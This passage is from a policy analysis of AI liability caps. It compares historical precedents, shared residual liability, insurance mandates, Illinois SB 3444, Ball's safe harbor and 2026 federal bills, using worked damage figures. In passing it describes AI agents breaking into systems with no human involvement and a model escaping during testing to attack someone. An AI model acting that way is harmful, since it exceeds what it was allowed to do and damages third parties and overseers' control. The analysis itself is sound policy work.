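Gross negligence usually means extreme carelessness, so a real exception would probably work more like the third row than the fourth. Courts may also decide unpredictably. It took four years for a judge to find BP grossly negligent. A statute could make the standard clearer by listing the safety measures a developer must take to keep its cap, although such a list would soon be out of date.

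The shipowners' test would work badly for AI. Because it depends on what the owner knew, it would discourage developers from testing their models for dangerous abilities. Under a gross negligence test, a court could treat failure to test as misconduct.

### How a cap changes over time

Inflation reduces the real value of a fixed cap, which benefits the firm. The Oil Pollution Act's $75 million limit for offshore facilities stayed the same from 1990 until January 2015, when BOEM (2014) raised it to $133.65 million to match the rise in consumer prices. By then, $75 million was worth about 56 percent of what it had been in 1990. Congress now requires regular adjustments, which the Coast Guard's *Consumer Price Index Adjustments of Oil Pollution Act of 1990 Limits* calls "necessary to preserve the deterrent effect" of the Act.

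International limits can take even longer to change. Gard's *Increased limits of liability enter into force in 2015* explains that inflation eroded the shipping limits governments agreed in 1976, and that a 1996 agreement replaced them with limits about 250 percent higher. That agreement did not take effect until 2004, according to IMO's *Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC)*. Britain avoided such a wait for its nuclear operators by legislating the increases in advance. Their limit started at €700 million in 2022 and rises by €100 million a year until it reaches €1.2 billion.

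The Price-Anderson total also depends on the number of reactors. In 2005, *Senate Report 109-99* put it at about $10.7 billion, with 103 reactors each owing up to $100.6 million. The amount per reactor has since risen by 65 percent but the total by only 52 percent, mainly because the pool has eight fewer reactors. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that owners are preparing to restart three closed reactors, which would add about $500 million if all three joined the pool.

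An AI developer's growth weakens a fixed cap much more than inflation does. At 3 percent inflation, a $20 billion cap would take about 23 years to lose half its real value. The same cap would have equaled a third of Anthropic's market value in 2025, when the company was worth around $60 billion. By November 2026, it would have equaled little more than 1 percent, and adjusting the cap for inflation would hardly have changed that.

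If a firm shrank and the most it could pay fell from $100 billion to $15 billion, a $20 billion cap would stop protecting it.

### Making rivals pay the rest

The Price-Anderson Act makes the whole industry help pay for one operator's accident. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, similarly proposes making the other frontier developers cover damages that one AI developer cannot pay, each in proportion to its own risk. A formula could estimate that risk from training compute, the number of parameters in a firm's models and its revenue from AI. Friedman models the proposal on the state funds that make solvent insurers pay claims against insolvent ones.

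If a firm that can pay $100 billion causes a $500 billion catastrophe, its four rivals would owe the remaining $400 billion. A rival with a 40 percent share would owe $160 billion. Victims would recover everything if all the rivals could pay.

The scheme would not directly make the responsible firm more careful, because the firm would lose $100 billion either way. Its rivals would have to pressure it to take more care. In the original example, raising this firm's safety spending from $0.69 billion to $1.5 billion would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent and save the rivals $1.6 billion in expected payments. The firm would be about $0.4 billion worse off, so its rivals could pay it to take more care and still be better off.

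Friedman expects rivals to influence each other in less direct ways. They might agree on safety standards and outside audits, or insure each other through a jointly owned company that charged safer members less. They would also have more reason to share tools for controlling AI systems. At present, a developer gains little from creating such a tool, because others can copy it and the developer would not pay for the worst accidents.

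The nuclear industry offers some evidence that companies can police each other. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares safety advice. It once told a utility's board and the federal regulator that the utility had ignored warnings, which led to the firing of the chief executive and chief operating officer. But Trout attributes the industry's self-regulation to peer pressure, the threat of government action and a shared dependence on public trust, not to retrospective premiums. Many utilities had local monopolies at the time, so they lost little by helping each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and have more reason to keep their methods secret.

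One objection is moral hazard, since a firm may take more risks if others will pay for the harm. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the responsible firm use up its own money first. Friedman also considers letting rivals pay earlier, because bankruptcy might destroy a firm close to an important safety discovery. If rivals paid for everything above $20 billion, victims would still get their money, but the responsible firm would have the same incentives as under a $20 billion cap. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans the firm must repay, which would restore some of its incentive.

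The formula for dividing the bill is harder to design. Friedman wants safer firms to pay less, but compute, parameters and revenue mostly measure a firm's size, so a developer that doubled its safety testing would owe as much as before. The formula would need to include the quality of a firm's safeguards, which is difficult for outsiders to judge.

Sharing the cost could also spread the financial damage. A $160 billion payment might bankrupt a careful developer, especially if the catastrophe had already frightened customers away from AI. American courts would struggle to collect from Chinese developers, so American developers might have to pay for Chinese accidents they couldn't influence. Large developers might also use safety agreements to keep start-ups out of the market. Friedman thinks genuine safety cooperation would survive an antitrust challenge, but suggests an explicit exemption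 to remove any doubt, though it would need to be narrow.

Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would do little if courts rarely held developers liable. A low cap would also weaken it. With a $20 billion cap, the firm in the example could pay everything it owed, so its rivals would owe nothing and victims would collect $20 billion instead of $500 billion. With a $300 billion cap, the firm would still pay the $100 billion it has, but its rivals would owe $200 billion instead of $400 billion. Under shared residual liability, a cap can therefore reduce what victims collect even when it is far above what the responsible firm could pay.

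## Testing actual AI liability proposals

A liability bill can change much more than the cap. Strict liability can increase the share of a harm that the developer owes, compulsory insurance can increase the amount it is able to pay, and a safe harbor can remove its liability altogether. To test a bill, answer the same seven questions under existing law and under the bill, then compare the payments:

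1. Cap (K): What is the most a developer could owe for one incident, and does the limit cover punitive damages, cleanup costs and civil penalties?
2. Payment ceiling (W): How much could victims collect without a cap, counting insurance and subtracting what other creditors would take?
3. Franchise value (V): Would the business survive the accident, so that its future profits could help pay for the harm?
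4. Corporate structure: Which company would be liable, and could a developer escape by moving the risky work to another one?
5. Recovery ratio (r): How much of the harm would the bill's liability rule let victims recover?
6. Tail: How much of the developer's expected liability comes from harms large enough for the bill to change the payment?
7. Exceptions: What conduct would cost a developer its protection, and which kinds of accident does the bill leave out?

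### Trout's cap with compulsory insurance

Trout's 2024 proposal covers "Critical AI Occurrences," meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might identify them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of weapon involved, or damage to critical infrastructure. The developer would be liable up to a cap even if it had been careful, and victims could not sue anyone else.

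Trout would set the cap well above what developers could be expected to pay, but does not name an amount. Trout expects that raising a cap above $200 billion would make developers only slightly more careful. A firm that can pay $100 billion can lose at most that amount with or without a $200 billion cap, so the cap does not weaken its incentive to take care.

Strict liability would probably strengthen that incentive. Suppose victims can recover a quarter of their losses under existing law and all of them under strict liability. After a $50 billion accident, the firm would pay $12.5 billion under existing law and $50 billion under Trout's proposal.

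Insurance makes the most difference when a firm's assets are small compared with the harm it could cause. If a start-up that can pay $10 billion causes a $500 billion catastrophe, victims collect $10 billion under any cap above that amount. If the law requires the start-up to insure itself up to a $200 billion cap, victims collect $200 billion.

The effect on care depends on how insurers set their premiums. On the probability curve from the original $500 billion example, the start-up spends nothing on safety if it is uninsured, and the chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent. If its premium matched the risk it created, it would act as though it had the whole $200 billion at stake and spend $1.04 billion on safety, which would reduce the risk to 0.25 percent. If the premium were the same however careful it was, it would still spend nothing.

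Trout does not expect pricing and monitoring alone to produce the best level of care. But insurers would almost certainly have to pool their money to cover such large risks, which would remove the competition that normally discourages each of them from funding safety research. With few past accidents to study, they would also have to research how an AI catastrophe could happen and inspect the companies they insure. Trout also expects them to lobby for stricter safety rules.

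Another argument for insurance is that it counters overconfidence, in rich developers as well as poor ones. Trout suggests that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks, a version of the "winner's curse," in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. A premium makes the company pay now for a distant liability, whatever its managers believe about the danger.

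Trout's main premise about the cap is harder to defend now. Anthropic had about $200 billion in cash in late 2026, and its market value exceeded that by about $1.3 trillion. If a quarter of that excess survived an accident, the company could pay roughly $525 billion, leaving aside other creditors. A $200 billion cap would then save it $300 billion after a $500 billion catastrophe. If the accident destroyed the business, Anthropic would have only its cash, so the cap would make almost no difference.

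The premise that developers are judgment-proof therefore holds for Anthropic only if the accident ruins its business. It holds for small developers such as Mistral after any very large accident. It was always doubtful for Alphabet and Microsoft, which have much larger businesses outside AI.

Raising the cap above Anthropic's ceiling would restore the premise but make the insurance impossible to buy. Companies can currently get at most about $20 billion of commercial coverage, only a tenth of what Anthropic could pay from its cash. Trout envisions government reinsurance or indemnification for risks that private insurers cannot cover, and at this scale the government would have to provide most of the money.

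Even a cap below Anthropic's ceiling might leave victims better off, because Trout's package combines the cap with a change to strict liability. If victims could recover only a quarter of their losses under existing law, Anthropic would pay $125 billion after a $500 billion catastrophe. Under strict liability with a $200 billion cap, it would pay $200 billion. On these assumptions, the package would reduce Anthropic's payment only for harms above $800 billion.

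Exclusive liability may be the weakest part of the proposal. Trout wants it because it reduces litigation and makes insurers more willing to offer coverage. But if a thinly funded subsidiary counted as the developer, the law might also protect its parent company from liability. Victims would then depend almost entirely on the insurance. Making the whole corporate group liable would close this gap.

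### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois SB 3444 was the reverse of a cap because it would have left a developer fully liable for smaller harms but removed its liability for some of the largest. A developer that caused $0.9 billion of property damage could have owed that amount in full, while one that caused $2 billion could have owed nothing.

The bill's text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), protected developers from liability for "critical harms." A critical harm had to involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage to property rights. A frontier model also had to cause or materially enable it in one of two ways:

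- through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or
- by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

The second condition leaves out many expensive incidents. If criminals directed an AI model through each step of a cyberattack, the developer could still have owed damages, since humans had intervened. A faulty update like CrowdStrike's would probably not have met the condition either, unless a person who made the same mistake would have committed a crime. The bill would have protected developers when their agents acted on their own to attack other people's systems. In those cases, victims may have nobody else to sue.

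The wording about property also matters, because an attack that cost businesses $5 billion in lost sales but did little damage to property might have stayed below the threshold, leaving the developer liable. The threshold for deaths could be reached with much smaller damages. At the September 11 fund's average of about $2.1 million per death, the developer would owe about $200 million for 99 deaths and nothing if there were one more.

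Once damage exceeds a liability cap, the developer has no financial reason to limit it further. SB 3444 could have given the developer a reason to let the damage grow. Suppose an AI agent has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $5 billion of property damage, and a shutdown system would limit the damage to $800 million. Under strict liability without the bill, the system would reduce the developer's expected damages from $50 million a year to $8 million. Under the bill, the developer would owe nothing for the $5 billion loss but would still be liable for the $800 million one, so the system would raise its expected damages from zero to $8 million a year. A developer that considered only damages would refuse the system even if it were free.

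A real developer would also worry about its reputation, and a court might find that refusing a free safeguard was reckless. But the same incentive would also affect litigation. After an accident that caused close to $1 billion in damage, the developer would want to prove that the damage exceeded that threshold, and the victims would want to prove that it did not.

The bill would also have affected developers of every size. A $20 billion cap does not help a firm that can pay only $5 billion, but SB 3444 would have saved that firm $5 billion after a $50 billion catastrophe. In the Pareto model with α equal to 1, a smallest harm of $100 million, and a firm that can pay $100 billion, the bill would remove 71 percent of the firm's expected payments if every harm of $1 billion or more met the bill's definition. A $1 billion cap would remove 58 percent, and a $20 billion cap would remove 20 percent.

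The bill protected a developer only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a report on the model's risks. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, safeguards and cybersecurity, but the bill set no minimum standard for any of them. A developer could skip these documents if it foresaw no material difference in abilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated.

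A developer with a similar protocol could instead qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by giving a US agency access to its models for testing. Outside testing could have done more for safety than a published description, but the developer would not have needed the agency to approve the model.

The bill would have applied only to claims governed by Illinois law. Courts often apply the law of the place where the victim was injured, and Illinois has about 4 percent of the US population. If a $500 billion catastrophe affected the whole country evenly, the bill might have removed only about $20 billion of the developer's liability. A federal law with the same wording could have removed all of the developer's liability.

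OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying the bill's approach reduced "the risk of serious harm" while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). It also hoped that state laws would help shape a national framework. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes this support as a shift for OpenAI, which had mostly fought restrictive bills.

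Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent and recklessness are not the usual tests for highly dangerous activities, where fault often does not matter. Gabriel Weil objected that developers would get almost complete protection for meeting a very weak requirement.

The critics have the better case. The protection began at $1 billion, about half a percent of Anthropic's cash, so it would have covered many harms that developers can easily pay for. This weakens the possible defense that no developer can pay for the worst catastrophes. A state can also require developers to publish safety protocols, which might help regulators and researchers, without giving up victims' claims.

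The bill failed to advance. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the bill's deadline four times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. In early July, Governor JB Pritzker signed a different bill, SB 315. Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* explains that the new law does not itself let individuals sue over harm from AI. Victims would therefore have to rely on other laws, including ordinary tort law.

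### Ball's safe harbor for certified developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, instead proposes that a government commission license private organizations to set safety standards and audit AI developers every year. Developers could choose whether to join. Those that met a private regulator's standards would be protected from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of their models.

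The safe harbor would not protect a developer if one of its own models escaped during testing and attacked someone, so it would not cover the Hugging Face attack. Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers would also lose their protection. Claims under statutes such as consumer protection laws would remain.

Ball argues that AI resembles electricity or the telephone network, and that victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company. Intelligence has so many possible uses that developers might foresee almost any crime, and making them pay for all of these crimes would be like charging them for the harms of civilization. Ball also worries that juries without technical knowledge would set the first AI safety standards, and that one bad ruling could delay American developers by months in their competition with China.

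The comparison with a phone company is only partly convincing. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can test whether the model helps with weapons, refuse dangerous requests and ban the people who make them. Phone companies have much less control over what their customers say. The comparison is stronger for a developer that lets people download its model, because it can't monitor how they use it, although it chose to release the model that way.

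Ball also points out that tort law is an expensive way to compensate people. Only about half of the money defendants pay reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries. But that program pays victims from a fund, which Ball's outline does not include. If a certified developer were merely negligent, victims of misuse would have to sue the criminal, who might be unknown or have no money.

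Ball replaces the deterrence that liability provides with standards, audits and the threat of losing certification. Suppose that in the original $500 billion example, the whole risk comes from misuse and the firm can pay $100 billion. Outside the scheme, it spends $0.69 billion on safety and expects to pay $0.5 billion in damages, so it will join if meeting the standard costs less than the total of $1.19 billion.

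| Cost of meeting the standard | Does the firm join? | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | Yes | 1.1% |
| $1.1 billion | Yes | 0.2% |
| $1.3 billion | No | 0.5% |

A demanding standard can therefore make the firm safer than liability would, even though the firm could not pay for the catastrophe. But a weak standard more than doubles the risk. The comparison assumes auditors can tell whether the firm has met the standard.

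Private regulators might compete for customers by requiring less of them. Ball would address this by letting the government revoke a negligent regulator's license, which would end the protection of every company it certified. Like shared residual liability, this would give developers a reason to care about each other's conduct. But if one regulator certified most of the large developers, the government might hesitate to remove protection from all of them at once.

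Another difficulty is that the safe harbor is worth only as much as the liability it removes. If victims had a one-in-four chance of winning their case, the firm in the example would join only if meeting the standard cost less than $0.5 billion. A start-up that could pay only $5 billion would join only if it cost less than $100 million, even if its victims were certain to win. Ball's scheme therefore needs strong liability outside it to persuade developers to accept strict standards, and it has the least influence on judgment-proof firms. (The good reputation that comes with certification might attract some of them anyway.)

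Ball also suggests a more limited version that would protect developers only when property damage was below $500 million. For larger harms, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise, or the developer could have no protection. The option with no protection above $500 million is the opposite of SB 3444, because it leaves the developer liable for the harms it most needs a reason to prevent. Ball acknowledges that a neutral party would have to estimate the damage before a lawsuit.

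The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a later draft bill by Ball (2025), has a different emphasis. One of its stated purposes is to "clarify and reinforce the common law" as a way to hold AI developers accountable.

### The federal debate in late 2026

The Trump administration says it wants developers to remain liable. On September 15, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee to be wary of AI leaders who asked for a liability exemption. He said the best way to guarantee safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reported Bessent's claim that the labs wanted a "liability shield" from the government.

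Wright (2026) reports in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had instead asked for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law so that competing labs could discuss safety standards. Such a waiver would not stop victims from suing or reduce what they could collect. Bessent saw it as a step toward letting a few companies write their own rules, a concern separate from liability. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company did not think it needed a waiver.

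OpenAI's support for SB 3444 is closer to what Bessent described, but that was a state bill, and Anthropic had opposed it.

Rejecting an exemption preserves only the liability that already exists. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents establish who must pay for damage by AI agents or how careful their developers must be. The customer who sets up an agent also influences what it does, so developers and customers can blame each other. These obstacles would protect a developer much as a low cap does if they let victims recover only a tenth of their losses.

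The White House's new AI task force warned developers on October 9 that they must report incidents and repair any harm, but did not say what would happen if they didn't. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, without anyone being liable.

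Members of Congress have proposed ways to fill this gap. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, first described a bill that would make developers liable for reckless design and customers liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would create criminal and civil liability for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

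The bill's test for developers seems stricter than recklessness and is close to negligence. According to the Taiwanese reporter 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The bill would therefore help victims of a careless developer, but only if the harm came from hacking.

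Its criminal penalties could deter even a judgment-proof firm. Murphy said that executives might go to prison if their products caused damage. A bankrupt company has no more money to lose as the damage grows, but its executives would still want to stay out of prison. Prosecutors would have to prove who was responsible, which may be difficult in a company where many people and AI agents share the work.

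A draft bill that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on October 7 would go further. According to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, also urged senators to adopt strict liability.

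Strict liability would increase the recovery ratio because victims would not have to prove carelessness. But it would not increase what a developer could pay, and in the original example it makes no firm more careful than an accurately applied negligence rule does. The CLAIM Act would therefore need an insurance or asset requirement to make judgment-proof firms more careful about the largest harms. The Act could also make Ball's safe harbor more attractive if Congress combined the two.

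The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* describes an earlier bill that covers a wider range of harms. The bill would apply product liability law to AI systems, so that victims and attorneys general could sue over defective designs or missing warnings. Reports on these bills do not mention a cap on damages.

A bill drafted by Anthropic sets a $1 billion threshold for government intervention. The threshold does not cap liability, so a developer that caused $2 billion of harm could still owe the full amount.

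### What each proposal would make a developer pay

Suppose a customer recklessly sets loose an AI agent, which breaks into other companies' systems with no further human involvement and damages their property. The developer was negligent but not reckless. It has published its safety documents, and a private regulator has certified it under Ball's scheme. It can pay $100 billion from its own resources. Victims can prove all their losses, and each proposal applies to all their claims.

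If the developer had taken reasonable care, it would owe nothing under existing negligence law, SB 3444, Ball's proposal or the Hawley–Murphy bill, but it would owe the same amounts as a negligent developer under Trout's proposal and the CLAIM Act. The table shows what victims would collect from the negligent developer and its insurers. Both rows for Trout assume a $200 billion cap, and the second also assumes the developer has the most insurance a company can currently buy.

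| Proposal | $0.5 billion harm | $5 billion harm | $50 billion harm | $500 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing negligence law | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Trout, insured up to the cap | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion |
| Trout, with $20 billion of insurance | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | $120 billion |
| SB 3444 | $0.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
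| Ball, full safe harbor | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Ball, safe harbor only below $500 million | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| CLAIM Act draft | $0.5 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion |
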